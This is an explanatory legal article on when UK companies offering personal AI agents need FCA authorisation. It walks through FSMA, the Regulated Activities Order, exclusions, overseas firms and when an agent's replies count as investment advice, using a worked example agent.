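# When an AI agent needs authorisation from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority

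## What the FCA said in November 2026, and the law behind it

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) licenses most financial firms in the United Kingdom and supervises how they treat their customers. A company that wants to advise people on investments, arrange loans for them or run their portfolios generally first needs a licence, which the law calls authorisation. On 24 November 2026 the FCA told technology companies, social media platforms and financial firms that some personal AI agents come under the same requirement. A personal AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a consumer, such as buying, paying or applying, rather than only answering questions. The FCA warned that some of these products will need authorisation at launch and others will come to need it later.

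Whether a company needs authorisation to offer an AI agent depends on what the agent does for its user. The company probably doesn't need authorisation if the agent only explains how a savings account works. If the agent picks funds, applies for loans or trades shares, the company may well need it, even if it considers itself a provider of software or AI rather than a financial firm.

### The perimeter and the general prohibition

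Parliament decides which financial activities need authorisation, and the FCA works within that decision. Regulators and lawyers call the boundary of these activities the perimeter. The main law behind it is the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (FSMA). Section 19 contains the general prohibition, which bars any person from carrying on a regulated activity in the UK, or purporting to, without being authorised or exempt. "Person" includes companies but not software, which has no legal personality and cannot hold a licence, so the duty always falls on some business. That is usually the business offering the agent, but when several companies share the work, it takes some care to work out which of them is carrying on the activity.

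A regulated activity is, roughly, one listed in the Regulated Activities Order 2001, which the Treasury made under the Act and amends from time to time. Someone has to carry on the activity by way of business, and in most cases it has to relate to a kind of investment that the Order also lists. "Investment" has a much wider meaning here than in ordinary speech and includes bank deposits, insurance policies and many consumer loans. The Order also contains exclusions, which take an activity out of regulation even though it fits the general description.

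A company with an AI agent can comply with section 19 and still break other laws. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 ban providing payment services without authorisation or registration, so a company might break them by starting a payment. Section 21 of FSMA restricts financial promotions, which are invitations or inducements to engage in investment activity, communicated in the course of business. This restriction can apply even to a company that carries on no regulated activity, so a company might break it by letting its agent send a message that counts as a financial promotion.

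A licence also covers only the activities listed in the firm's permissions. If a firm with permission only for credit broking (introducing borrowers to lenders, among other things) has an app that begins to manage customers' share portfolios, it breaches section 20 of the Act, which deals with authorised firms that act outside their permissions. It does not breach the general prohibition, because it is authorised. Someone judging an agent therefore needs to compare each of its features with the firm's permissions, which are shown on the FCA's public register, as well as check that the firm has a licence.

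### An example agent

Suppose that a technology company with no licence offers UK users a personal AI agent. It runs on a general-purpose AI, that is, a model not built for finance in particular, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The user chats with it and can connect it to bank and investment accounts. It has six features that touch on money:

- It explains savings products, for instance how a fixed-rate account differs from an easy-access one.
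- It reads the user's bank accounts, held with several banks, and shows balances and spending in one place.
- It recommends a fund, by name.
- It applies for a £3,000 loan on the user's behalf.
- It pays the user's bills.
- It rebalances a £10,000 portfolio, selling some holdings and buying others to bring the mix back to a target. Whether it asks the user first turns out to matter a good deal.

Although the user sees one product, it is closer to six services for the purposes of authorisation, and whether authorisation is needed can differ for each. Explaining savings products most likely falls outside the regulatory perimeter. Each of the other features comes close to a regulated activity, and the activity is different for nearly every feature.

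The company might also launch in good faith with the explanations alone and add the other features over a year of software updates. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes this route: an application that at first only presents financial information can later take on functions that bring it within the perimeter. This gradual growth makes it hard to know when to ask a lawyer. With a general-purpose agent, there may not even be an update to review. If the agent can operate a web browser, it may be able to fill in a loan application even though nobody at the company built a loan feature.

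### The run-up in October and November

The FCA had already taken a position on personal AI agents jointly with the three other members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which describes itself as a voluntary forum (DRCF, 2026). Those members are the Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, which deals with data protection, and Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety.

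On 30 October the four regulators published a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on their existing work and on how current law applies to personal AI agents. KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026) relays the statement's main point from a report in the technology magazine CIO: competition, consumer, data protection, online safety, financial services, payments and cyber security law all apply to these products, and an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". An organisation therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent decided on its own to carry out the regulated activity.

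A little over two weeks later, on 16 November, the regulators wrote to the Chancellor, the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, the Secretary of State for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the Minister for AI. The DRCF (2026) published the letter the same day. The letter's tone was less patient. The regulators acknowledged that some firms had come to them in good time and been helpful, but complained that contact with developers as a whole "has not been consistently early or open". *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes this passage.

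For the rest of the letter, KBY Technologies relies on two published summaries, which agree on the main points. Firms must meet their legal obligations before launch, including checking whether the service needs authorisation or registration. They must deal with fraud and scams, personal data going where users would not expect, and misleading recommendations or decisions. Users must stay in control. One of the summaries, from the legal publisher LexisNexis, adds that firms must assess later changes to a product against the same requirements, which is relevant to the example agent and its year of updates. The regulators also told banks and telecoms companies that strike deals with agent providers that their duties to their own customers continue when those customers act through an agent.

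The letter reportedly told ministers that several personal agents were about to launch in the UK, but it is less clear which ones. Loosemore, a blogger, gives Meta's Muse as an example of the kind of product at issue, but this is not firm evidence of a UK launch date.

### The statement of 24 November

The FCA published its statement as a web page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop and deploy agentic AI products in financial services. According to *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026), companies were by then moving from testing agents to deploying them, and the FCA was already talking to companies that plan to offer personal agents to UK consumers.

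The FCA accepts that agents can widen access to financial tools and information. But it worries that they can also "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity", as quoted in Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), and blur the protections consumers have for their money and data. There is some evidence that consumers are already confused. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports a July survey by the FCA of 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were thinking of buying some. Among the younger respondents, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. In a larger survey by the FCA's researchers in April, of 5,026 users of retail financial services, only 40% recognised that someone who took advice on investment options from a general-purpose AI tool would have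 no formal route to recourse if it went wrong. Both surveys asked about tools that give information or advice, and there is more for people to misunderstand when an agent can also act on their behalf.

Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA is mainly concerned with agents that go beyond providing information by starting transactions, moving money, arranging borrowing or making investment decisions, at speed and scale. A company with such an agent must identify which of these activities need authorisation. Stan summarises this in a rule of thumb that an agent needs authorisation when it stops giving information and starts acting.

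Whether an agent acts or only produces words is a fair guide to what worries the FCA, but it is not a reliable legal test. An agent can need authorisation without acting, and can act without needing it. The example agent only produces words when it recommends a fund, but financial advice is on the FCA's own list of activities that may need authorisation. The Payment Services Regulations cover reading bank accounts, even though this moves no money. An agent that cancels a user's gym membership is acting, but the Regulated Activities Order doesn't cover gym memberships.

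According to Albu, the list consists of payment services, financial promotions, authorised information services, credit broking or intermediation, and financial advice. UK law has no regulated activity called "authorised information services", and a list of things that may require authorisation is unlikely to include something already authorised. The phrase is very probably a slip for account information services, the online services that gather and present data from a user's payment accounts. If so, the list includes the example agent's account-reading feature.

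The FCA's list gives only examples, so the lists in the legislation are the ones to check. Business Quarter also mentions arranging financial products, and neither account includes managing investments, the regulated activity most likely to cover an agent that rebalances a portfolio. The listed activities also fall under different rules. Financial advice and credit broking come under the general prohibition, and payment services come under the 2017 Regulations. For financial promotions, a company may not need its own authorisation if an authorised firm approves the message.

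The FCA said that describing a business as a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation, because Parliament sets the boundary. It also acknowledged that the legal questions can be complex, especially where a large language model relies on personalised context. This difficulty is fairly new. Much of the law on advice was written when a firm knew whether it was tailoring what it said to a customer. Suppose the example agent's user mentions a new baby in March and a credit card debt in April, and in May asks what to do with £5,000. The model may well draw on all of this, and its answer then starts to look like advice based on that person's circumstances, although the company never designed an advice feature and perhaps never meant to offer one.

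The November statement classifies products by what they do rather than what they were built for, which seems to conflict with the FCA's view a month earlier. In October, EconoTimes reported that the FCA considered general-purpose chatbots to be outside its remit, but tools built specifically to give financial advice likely to be within it. The two positions may be consistent if the October view covered only chatbots that answer general questions, with no access to accounts and no power to act. But a company should not rely on the October view for a general-purpose agent that remembers its user's salary and can apply for a loan.

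The FCA also wants AI providers to use disclaimers that explain the limits of their models' financial information and advice. The disclaimers should be clear, consistent and proportionate, and the providers should back them up with operational safeguards. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, had asked providers of general-purpose AI for the same disclaimers in an October speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), without setting a deadline. A disclaimer may well help some of the people who wrongly think that a chatbot's answers are regulated. But it is hard to see how it could settle whether a company needs a licence, because a disclaimer, like calling the company a technology provider, does not change what the agent does.

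Much of the statement is for firms that are already authorised. A firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether the firm built the AI system or bought it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and what controls it needs, in real time and under stress. The FCA pointed them to the Consumer Duty, its requirement that firms act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

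Licensed firms should also prepare for customers who use an agent to deal with them. A bank needs to work out how to tell that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and where the customer can turn if something goes wrong. The FCA asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments that an agent instructs, or payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities would follow if they did. This could affect the example company before the question of authorisation does, because a bank that is unsure about those liabilities may refuse the agent's bill payments.

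According to Business Quarter, the FCA's separate guidance for consumers is that they can approve each transaction or let the agent operate within limits they set beforehand, and that they should find out what protection they have if an AI-assisted transaction goes wrong. Some may face these choices soon. In the April survey, 20% said they would probably or definitely use an AI tool that can act on its own within preset instructions or goals. *The Mills Review*, an FCA study of AI in retail finance published in July, also predicts that today's tools will evolve into agents that carry out tasks for consumers.

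The FCA added that it has powers to step in where companies offer regulated services without authorisation, and that it will use them if necessary. It pointed companies to its AI Lab for help with testing and announced an Agentic Policy Sprint. It also said it would post regular updates on a dedicated web page and keep assessing services delivered through agents as they change. Within a week, on 30 November, the FCA said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers and outlined "good and poor practice" for firms (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

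### What legal weight the statement has

The FCA calls the contents of its page "expectations" and Albu calls them guidance, but neither term makes them law. It helps to compare the page with the other texts a company might have to read.

- Statute, and the orders and regulations that ministers make under it, bind everyone. FSMA, the Regulated Activities Order and the Payment Services Regulations belong here, and they fix the perimeter. When a case comes to court, these are the texts that the judge applies.
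- The FCA makes rules under powers that FSMA gives it, normally after a consultation, and publishes them in its Handbook. They mostly bind authorised firms. The FCA cannot use them to turn an unregulated activity into a regulated one.
- Formal guidance explains how the FCA reads the law. On authorisation, the main text is the Perimeter Guidance Manual, which is also part of the Handbook. It does not bind the courts, though a court may find it persuasive, and the FCA undertakes to treat people who act in line with it as having complied with the requirement in question.
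- A web page of expectations ranks no higher than formal guidance and probably carries less weight.

The November page is arguably itself guidance in the Act's sense, since section 139A lets the FCA give such information and advice as it considers appropriate. This seems to make little practical difference. Formal guidance is valuable to a company because it gives the FCA's view of a particular set of facts, which is specific enough to rely on. According to Albu and Stan, the FCA mostly tells companies in the November statement to work out for themselves whether their agents carry out regulated activities. A company that assessed its agent carefully, as the page suggests, but wrongly concluded that it didn't need authorisation would still be in breach of section 19.

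A company does not break the law merely by ignoring an FCA web page or the joint statement of 30 October. The letter of 16 November is an even weaker source of obligations, because the regulators addressed it to ministers and not to companies. If an agent's features all fall outside the perimeter, the company needs no authorisation, whatever the FCA has said about agents in general.

The page gives a fairly good indication of where the FCA will look first, and of how little sympathy it is likely to have for a company that says it only supplied the software. After 24 November it will also be harder for anyone launching an agent in the UK to claim that they hadn't thought about authorisation. Whether authorisation is needed still depends on how the Act, the Order and the Regulations apply to each of the agent's features.

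## How to test whether an agent's work is regulated

A company has to test each function of its AI agent separately, because FSMA regulates activities, not products. The test is whether the function is a regulated activity under section 22 of FSMA, whether it has the UK link in section 19, and whether an exclusion in the Regulated Activities Order applies.

*PERG 2 Authorisation and regulated activities*, a chapter of the FCA's Perimeter Guidance Manual (PERG), breaks the test into about a dozen questions, starting with whether the activity is by way of business. The order does not affect the result, and with an AI agent it is easier to start with what the function does, because the company may not be sure of that.

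1. What does the function do? Write down what happens between the user's request and the result: which products the agent can name, which forms it can submit, who gets paid. Go by what the agent can do in practice and not by the product description.
2. Is this a listed activity? For personal AI agents the likeliest candidates are advising on investments, arranging, managing investments and credit broking. One function can match several.
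3. Does it concern a listed investment? Under article 4 of the Regulated Activities Order, the investment must also be one that goes with that activity. An ordinary savings account is a deposit, and deposits are on the list, but some activities cover only structured deposits, whose return depends on something like a share index. A few activities need no listed investment at all. Some concern information about a person's financial standing, so an agent that gets mistakes in its user's credit file corrected needs checking too.
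4. Does the company do it by way of business?
5. Does the company do it in the UK?
6. Does an exclusion or exemption apply? Most activities have their own exclusions, which the Order sets out directly after the activity, as the FCA's *PERG 2.8 Exclusions applicable to particular regulated activities* explains. Others apply to several activities at once.
7. Does a separate regime apply as well? The Payment Services Regulations are the main one for agents. If the company issues electronic money, it probably needs to look at the Electronic Money Regulations, because the Order covers only certain issuers, such as banks and credit unions.

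A company needs authorisation for a function if the answers to questions 2 to 5 are all yes and nothing under question 6 applies. If any of those answers is no, the function falls outside the general prohibition, but the company still has to answer question 7.

At question 6, the exclusion for businesses that do not otherwise carry on regulated activities is unlikely to cover a technology company's chat service that recommends funds. According to the FCA's *PERG 2.9 Regulated activities*, the exclusion covers an activity only so far as it is reasonably a necessary part of the company's other services, and only if the company receives no separate payment for it. A chat service can work without recommending funds. A similar exclusion for businesses that sell goods or supply services is not available when the customer is an individual, so it does not cover a consumer product. A company whose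 agent gives personal investment advice or manages portfolios may also count as an investment firm. If it does, article 4(4) of the Order removes both of these exclusions and several others, unless the company fits one of a short list of exemptions.

The guidance may not cover every regulated activity, so the Order itself is also worth checking. When the FCA updated its guidance chapter in March 2026, it noted that the text did not yet cover targeted support, a new regulated activity.

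### Who carries on the activity

Several companies usually contribute to what an AI agent does. In the example, one company might train the model, another offer the agent under its own name, and a third make a fund-comparison tool that the agent uses. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, the DRCF calls this the "many hands problem", in which the combined contributions of a model provider, a system provider and a deployer make it much harder to say who is liable for harm. For section 19, one only has to work out who carries on the activity, though that can be more than one company.

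The company that offers the agent is probably the one carrying out any regulated activity. It decides which features the agent has, holds the contract with the user, maintains the connections to the user's accounts and usually earns the money. If the agent recommends a fund, this company is most likely giving the advice, even though nobody there wrote the recommendation or could have predicted it.

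The model developer is usually further from the regulated activity. A developer that sells access to a general-purpose model without knowing what its customers are building is not obviously advising anyone on investments. But if it also offers an agent to consumers, it is in the same position as any other company that does so. The position is less clear if a developer builds a finance feature for a client company and takes a share of each sale. Its claim to be only a supplier gets weaker as it comes closer to choosing the products and earning from them.

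If an agent uses a connected tool, whether that work is regulated depends on what the tool does. A compound interest calculator does nothing regulated, but a tool that takes the user's age and savings and returns a single named fund may be giving advice. If it is, both the tool's maker and the company whose agent passes on the result may need authorisation. If the toolmaker is a licensed broker, its licence covers what the broker does, but not the company whose agent sends it orders.

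Under the FCA's guidance, a technology company is unlikely to escape the general prohibition by arguing that it is only helping a bank or broker to carry on that firm's business. The FCA accepts this kind of argument mainly from individuals. A bank employee who advises customers needs no licence, because the bank is carrying on the activity. The FCA's *PERG 2.3 The business element* extends this to some self-employed workers, depending on how closely the firm controls them, how far they are part of its business, whether they bear financial risk, whether they deal with customers in their own name and whether they serve other clients.

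The FCA gives the example of a self-employed agent who calls at people's homes to arrange small loans and collect repayments. That person is probably carrying on the lender's business if they meet certain conditions. These include that they work for only one lender, that the lender has permission for everything they do and accepts full responsibility for it, and that they tell customers whom they represent. A technology company whose AI agent deals with twenty lenders under its own brand would fail several of these conditions, and it also differs from the example because it is a company rather than an individual.

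A pure software supplier has a better argument, that it does not carry on the regulated activity at all. If a licensed bank puts the agent in its own app, under its own name and on its own terms, the bank is probably advising its customers and the supplier is selling it software.

### An AI agent and an agent in law

The word "agent" causes some confusion here because its legal and technical meanings differ. In law, an agent is a person with authority to act for someone else, the principal, and often to make contracts that bind the principal. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper that the regulators say is not policy, defines an AI agent as a system that takes in data, makes decisions and carries out actions. Even a recommender system can meet that definition.

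An AI agent cannot be an agent in law because it is not a person, but the company behind it can be. If the company's terms say that the user authorises the company to place orders for them, the company may be the user's agent in law, and dealing in investments as agent is a listed activity. If the terms say that the software only passes on the user's own instructions, the company is more likely to be arranging than dealing. The terms will not help much if they don't match what the product does.

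A broker may be unable to tell which of these it is dealing with. The Mills Review suggested a verifiable identity for AI agents, so that firms can see who is acting, for whom and with what authority. But the UK does not currently define agent identity, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in its account of the review.

### The argument that the user is acting alone

Another possible defence is that nobody carries on a regulated activity, because the user is acting alone and the agent is only a tool, like a spreadsheet. People who invest their own money do not generally need authorisation, so if this argument works, no one needs it.

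An agent's work is probably unregulated in some cases. For example, a user might download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer, connect it to their brokerage account and write a rule to sell a share if it falls below £4. No company hosts this agent or decides what it buys, and only the broker earns anything from the trade. It is hard to identify anyone other than the broker who is carrying on an activity by way of business.

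The example company is much more involved. It hosts the agent, updates it, maintains the account connections and decides which funds the agent can see. If the user types "find me something sensible for £5,000", the company's software picks the fund, not the user.

I think the argument also has a more basic weakness.

A company may have carried out a regulated activity even if the user gave the final approval to buy the fund. Advising and arranging both assume that someone else makes the investment, and a human adviser has still given advice when the client does the buying. The user's approval matters more for managing investments, where the activity depends on who has discretion over what is bought or sold.

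In a harder case, a company might sell an agent for a single payment and let it run entirely on the user's phone, but send it a new list of recommended funds every week. The weekly list probably means the company needs authorisation, though this is a matter of judgement. Users can also need authorisation if they use the agent for other people by way of business, for example if a bookkeeper has it pick funds for clients.

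### By way of business, when the agent is free

Offering an agent for free can still count as a business. The FCA treats this as a matter of judgement based on several factors, none of them likely to be conclusive: how continuous the activity is, whether it has a commercial element, its scale, and its size relative to the company's unregulated activities. A company that charges users nothing may still have good commercial reasons for doing so, such as selling advertising beside the answers, collecting commission from lenders or hoping that free users will later subscribe.

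The closest guidance on whether a free agent is provided by way of business concerns funeral plans. The FCA accepts that a burial society which provides plans to its own religious community on a not-for-profit basis is unlikely to be doing so by way of business. But it says one should look realistically at whether the services benefit, or form part of, wider commercial activities of the provider or an affiliate. Under that test, a social media company that gives away an agent to keep people looking at advertisements would probably be providing it by way of business.

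The Treasury has also adjusted the business test for particular activities:

- For shares, funds and similar investments, the company must carry on the business of engaging in the activity. This is narrower than the general test, because the regulated activity has to amount to a business in its own right. The FCA's *PERG 8.34 The business test* confirms that it applies to advising and arranging.
- For insurance distribution, the company must take up or pursue the activity for remuneration.
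- For credit broking, the general test applies without these changes.

The provider of a general-purpose chatbot has its best argument under the narrower test. If the chatbot mostly drafts emails and recommends a fund in one conversation out of ten thousand, its provider might say that it is not in the business of advising on investments. Gough Square Chambers (2023), a set of barristers, note similarly that even the general phrase "by way of business" is narrower than "in the course of business". A company that makes a loan in the course of some other business is not lending by way of business unless the lending itself has the characteristics of a business.

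Scale weakens this argument. If an agent has fifty million conversations a day and recommends a fund in one of every ten thousand, it makes 5,000 recommendations a day. The example company can hardly use the argument anyway, because it has a feature for recommending funds and presumably tells people about it.

### When the company is abroad

Section 418 of FSMA extends the meaning of "in the United Kingdom", mainly based on where the company is. It covers a company with its registered office in the UK if a UK office is responsible for the day-to-day management of the activity. It also covers a company with its head office abroad that carries on the activity from a UK establishment. The customer's location is irrelevant in both cases, so a company in Manchester can need authorisation for an agent that only people in Spain use.

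Neither case applies to a company in California with UK users and no UK office, so the question is where it carries on the activity in the ordinary sense. The FCA says someone abroad may be carrying on activities in the UK over the internet, even without a place of business there. This is fairly easy to apply to advice. If a user in Leeds reads the company's fund recommendation on their phone, the company is probably advising in the UK.

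It is harder to establish where a company manages investments. In one FCA example, a business has its management, custody and trades abroad but takes every investment decision in a UK office, and the FCA treats it as managing investments in the UK. By the same reasoning, a company that takes all its decisions abroad might be managing investments abroad. But it isn't obvious whether an AI agent takes its decisions in the data centre, in the office where staff set its limits, or on the user's phone. A company would be unwise to rely on the location of its server, because it can change that location overnight.

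If the activity does take place in the UK, the company may still have the overseas persons exclusion, in article 72 of the Regulated Activities Order. This is for companies that do not carry on the activity, or offer to, from a permanent place of business in the UK. How much it helps depends on the activity:

- Advising on investments falls outside regulation if the advice results from a "legitimate approach".
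- Arranging a deal in investments falls outside if the company makes the arrangements with an authorised or exempt person, such as a licensed UK broker.
- For managing investments, the article covers only the agreement to manage, again after a legitimate approach. It does not cover the managing itself.
- Credit broking is not in the article at all.

An approach is legitimate if the user came to the company unprompted, or if the company solicited or made the approach without breaching section 21, the restriction on financial promotions. This suits a foreign adviser whose UK client calls on their own initiative. It is harder for a consumer app to meet, because the company will want to advertise, and "let our agent choose your funds" is probably a financial promotion. If no authorised firm has approved the advertisement and no exemption applies, the company breaches section 21. Users who respond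 to the advertisement have not made a legitimate approach, so the company also loses the exclusion for the advice it gives them and may breach section 19.

The agent can cause the same problem by contacting users first with investment suggestions. To rely on the exclusion, the company would need to know how each user arrived and what prompted each piece of advice, and few companies that run consumer apps could reconstruct that.

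### When to run the test again

The FCA has said it will keep assessing agents as they change, and a company has to do the same. Some changes are especially likely to alter an answer:

- A new tool connection changes what the agent can do, and brings in another company whose role needs working out.
- Stored memory of the user's finances can turn an answer that was the same for everyone into one that fits a particular person, which matters for advice.
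- A model update may change the agent's behaviour without adding a feature. The new model might name a fund where the old one only described types of fund. The company can check this by putting the same few hundred money questions to both versions.
- A commission deal may supply the remuneration that the insurance test requires, and it strengthens the commercial element for other activities. It can also defeat the exclusion for businesses that do not otherwise carry on regulated activities, which is lost if the company receives separate payment.
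- A move from asking for approval to acting alone may take the company from arranging investments to managing them.

Different teams tend to make these decisions. The sales team signs the commission deal and the engineers switch on the memory, so whoever ran the original test may not hear about either.

The law also changes. According to an FCA consultation, new regulated activities for cryptoassets come into force on 25 October 2027, and companies that carry them on by way of business in the UK will have to apply for authorisation beforehand. The provider of an agent that buys bitcoin for its user could then fall within FSMA, even if the product stays the same.

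### A release that changes the answer

Suppose the example agent's company is based in Bristol and manages everything from there. When the loan feature launches in January, the agent only explains loans, such as what an annual percentage rate is or why a longer term can cost more in total. This is probably not a listed activity, so the test ends at question 2, and no separate regime seems to apply.

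In March the company connects the agent to eight lenders. A user can now tell the agent they need £3,000 for a new boiler. The agent picks a lender, fills in the application using the user's bank data, and submits it once the user taps "yes". The lender pays the company £25 for each loan it makes.

The agent now introduces a borrower to a lender and prepares the application, which is very likely credit broking. Most loans of this kind to individuals are regulated credit agreements, so the investment is on the list. The company does this continuously and for commission, which should satisfy the general business test, and it does so from Bristol. The exclusion for businesses that do not otherwise carry on regulated activities does not cover credit broking. Question 7 also needs another look, because the agent reads bank data to fill in the form.

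The company needs authorisation before it releases the feature, unless a narrower exclusion or exemption applies. The user's "yes" doesn't change this, since a borrower who agrees to an introduction has still been introduced. The lenders' licences don't change it either, because they cover the lenders' own activities. The model developer's position is probably the same as it was in January.

The company may even have needed authorisation a month before the release that it showed its lawyers. Suppose that a small update in February had the agent answer questions about borrowing with a link to one of the eight lenders, for the same £25. An introduction can be enough for credit broking, so the link may have required authorisation even though the agent was not yet filling in forms or applying for anything. The product team might well have logged the update as a change of content and not thought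 to show it to the lawyers.

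## When an agent's answers count as financial advice

An AI agent that only talks to its user can still need authorisation, because advising on investments is a regulated activity. Article 53 of the Regulated Activities Order, in *Part II Specified Activities*, covers advice to an investor or potential investor on the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment. It also covers advice on some related steps, such as redeeming an investment or using a right to buy more of it.

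The investment has to be a security, a structured deposit or a "relevant investment", a term that includes derivatives and insurance policies. Fund units are securities, so the example agent's fund recommendations meet this condition. An ordinary savings account is none of these. If a user asks where to keep £10,000 and the agent strongly recommends a particular easy-access account, the company is still probably not advising on investments.

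The FCA's *PERG 8.24 Advising on investments* splits the definition into five conditions. With an AI agent, the main difficulty is deciding whether a reply is advice or just information, and whether it concerns a particular investment.

### When information becomes advice

Advice involves opinion, according to the FCA's *PERG 8.28 Advice or information*, while information consists of facts and figures. An agent gives information when it explains a fund's terms, compares the risks and benefits of two funds, or tells the user that a share has reached £4. The same facts can become advice if, in the circumstances, they amount to a recommendation. The share alert, for example, is advice if the company providing the agent offered it on the basis that £4 is a good price to buy at.

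The FCA treats information as advice if it comes from a selection that involves a value judgment and so tends to influence the user's decision. This is a particular problem for language models. A user who asks about global index funds will usually get three or four of the many on sale, and perhaps nobody at the company knows why the model chose those. The company could argue that a model makes no judgment if it merely repeats the funds that appear most often in its training data, but relying on that argument would be risky. The user sees a few names with no explanation and will probably assume there was a reason for choosing them.

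The FCA's key question is whether an impartial observer would conclude that the customer could reasonably have understood the reply as advice. Much depends on what the customer asked. If they wanted a recommendation, any response is likely to count as advice, whereas a plain fact in answer to a factual question may be only information. A reply can be advice even if it leaves the decision to the customer, as in one FCA example where an adviser calls an investment a very good buy. Reminding users that the choice is theirs therefore does little to stop an agent's answers from counting as advice.

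The advice must also concern the merits of a transaction. In *PERG 8.29 Advice must relate to the merits*, the FCA counts advice not to buy a fund, to keep one, to choose either of two named funds, or to carry on with the same monthly payments. Recommending a stockbroker or explaining how to fill in an application form does not count under this article. Advice to move a holding from one investment platform to another is unlikely to count, because the user normally sells nothing.

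### Advice that names no product

An agent can express quite strong opinions without advising on a particular investment. The FCA's *PERG 8.26 The investment must be a particular investment* gives examples of such generic advice, such as advice to invest in Japan rather than Europe, or in investment trusts rather than unit trusts. Article 53 doesn't cover generic advice, so an unlicensed company's agent may tell a user to hold shares rather than bonds for the long term.

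Generic advice can become part of regulated advice because of what follows it. If the agent recommends investing in Japan and then names a Japanese share, the FCA treats the remark about Japan as part of the regulated advice. It does the same when generic advice leads up to a purchase that the company arranges. A user who hears that index funds are a sensible choice will very likely ask which one, and a company that checks its agent's replies one at a time may approve the general remark without noticing what it led to.

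### The wider test for companies without a licence

For a company with no authorisation, advice on the merits of a particular investment counts as financial advice, whether or not it is personal. Most authorised firms can use a narrower test, which counts only personal recommendations. A personal recommendation is advice to take a step on a particular investment, presented as suitable for the person or based on their circumstances. Many accounts of UK financial advice concentrate on personal recommendations, so a technology company can easily apply the wrong test.

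The difference dates from 3 January 2018, when the Treasury narrowed the definition of the activity for most authorised firms so that they could tell customers more without accidentally giving advice they had no permission to give. The FCA explained in *Changes to the Regulated Activities Order* that the definition stayed the same for unauthorised companies because consumers still needed protection from scams and from inappropriate advice by unregulated businesses.

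Under Article 53, the narrower test applies to "appropriately authorised" firms, meaning those authorised under FSMA for some regulated activity other than advising on investments or agreeing to do so. That activity doesn't need to have much to do with investments. On the article's wording, if the example company were authorised for credit broking because of its loan feature, the narrower test would apply to its fund feature too. Its agent could then tell users that a fund was good value without the company needing permission to advise, as long as the agent did not make a personal recommendation. A licence under the Payment Services Regulations alone probably wouldn't have this effect, because the article requires authorisation under FSMA.

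In *PERG 13.3 Investment Services and Activities*, part of its manual, the FCA defines "investment advice" as personal recommendations only. That definition helps to decide whether a company is an investment firm, but the FCA notes that the regulated activity is generally wider. A company that read only this chapter might build an agent that praises particular funds in the same words to everyone, believing that this isn't advice. The company would probably be breaching the general prohibition.

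### Five replies to a user with £10,000

Suppose a user tells the example agent they have £10,000 to invest. The table classifies five replies the agent might give. It compares the example company, which has no licence, with a firm that is authorised for some other activity but has no permission to advise.

| The agent's reply | Type of reply | Company with no licence | Firm authorised for another activity |
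|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation of what an index fund is | Information | Not regulated | Not regulated |
| "For money you can leave for ten years, choose index funds over cash" | Generic advice | Not regulated by itself | Not regulated by itself |
| Every global index fund on a platform that charges under 0.2% a year, cheapest first | Information | Probably not regulated | Probably not regulated |
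| "ABC Global is the best of these funds" | Advice on a particular investment | Regulated | Not regulated, unless the context makes it personal |
| "You won't need the money until 2040, so buy ABC Global" | Personal recommendation | Regulated | Regulated |

The list of cheap funds names particular investments, but the agent applies a factual filter, shows everything that matches and recommends nothing. The FCA's *PERG 8.30A Pre-purchase questioning (including decision trees)* says that a process like this need not involve advice. The company would find it harder to argue that the list isn't advice if the model left out half the matching funds, or if the user had asked which fund to buy.

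The remark that ABC Global is the best fund contains nothing about the user, so an authorised firm has more freedom to make it than an unauthorised one. An authorised bank could probably publish it on a website open to everyone, even without permission to advise. The example company cannot have its agent make it to a user who is thinking of investing, unless the company has authorisation or an exclusion applies. Even the bank should be careful in a private chat where the customer has just explained what the money is for.

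### Follow-up questions and remembered details

A helpful agent will probably ask the user questions before it answers, such as when they need the money, whether they have debts and how they would feel if the investment fell by 20%. The FCA calls this pre-purchase questioning. If the questions lead only to a type of fund, the result is generic advice. If they lead to particular funds, the FCA looks at the process and its outcome as a whole. Relevant factors include how the company described the service at the start, when it offered an opinion, how many products it highlighted and what its relationship is with their providers. The company is less likely to be giving regulated advice if it only helps the user find products with features the user considers important.

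The FCA applies similar reasoning to filters on investment websites. Filtering by price should not generally count as advice. Filtering by risk is also unlikely to be advice if the website takes each fund's risk level directly from the fund's documents and makes this clear. If the firm ranks other companies' funds by its own opinion of their risk, it is likely to be advising. It is also likely to be advising if the customer supplies much more information and the website combines it in a complicated way, because producing the results involves opinion and skill, "albeit automated".

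An open-ended conversation with a language model is almost always more complicated than these filters, because the user can type anything and no fixed rule connects what they type to the funds they see. A company might still stay within the guidance if it used the model only to turn the user's words into search settings, such as "global" and "under 0.2%", and then used an ordinary search to list every match.

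What an agent remembers about a customer mostly affects whether its recommendations are personal. According to the FCA's *PERG 8.30B Personal recommendations*, a customer who has given a firm details of their finances or goals, and returns through the same channel for a follow-on service, could reasonably expect the firm to use those details. Any recommendation then counts as based on the customer's circumstances. But someone who gave details for a mortgage and later buys shares through the firm's online dealing service cannot reasonably assume that the firm took those details into account.

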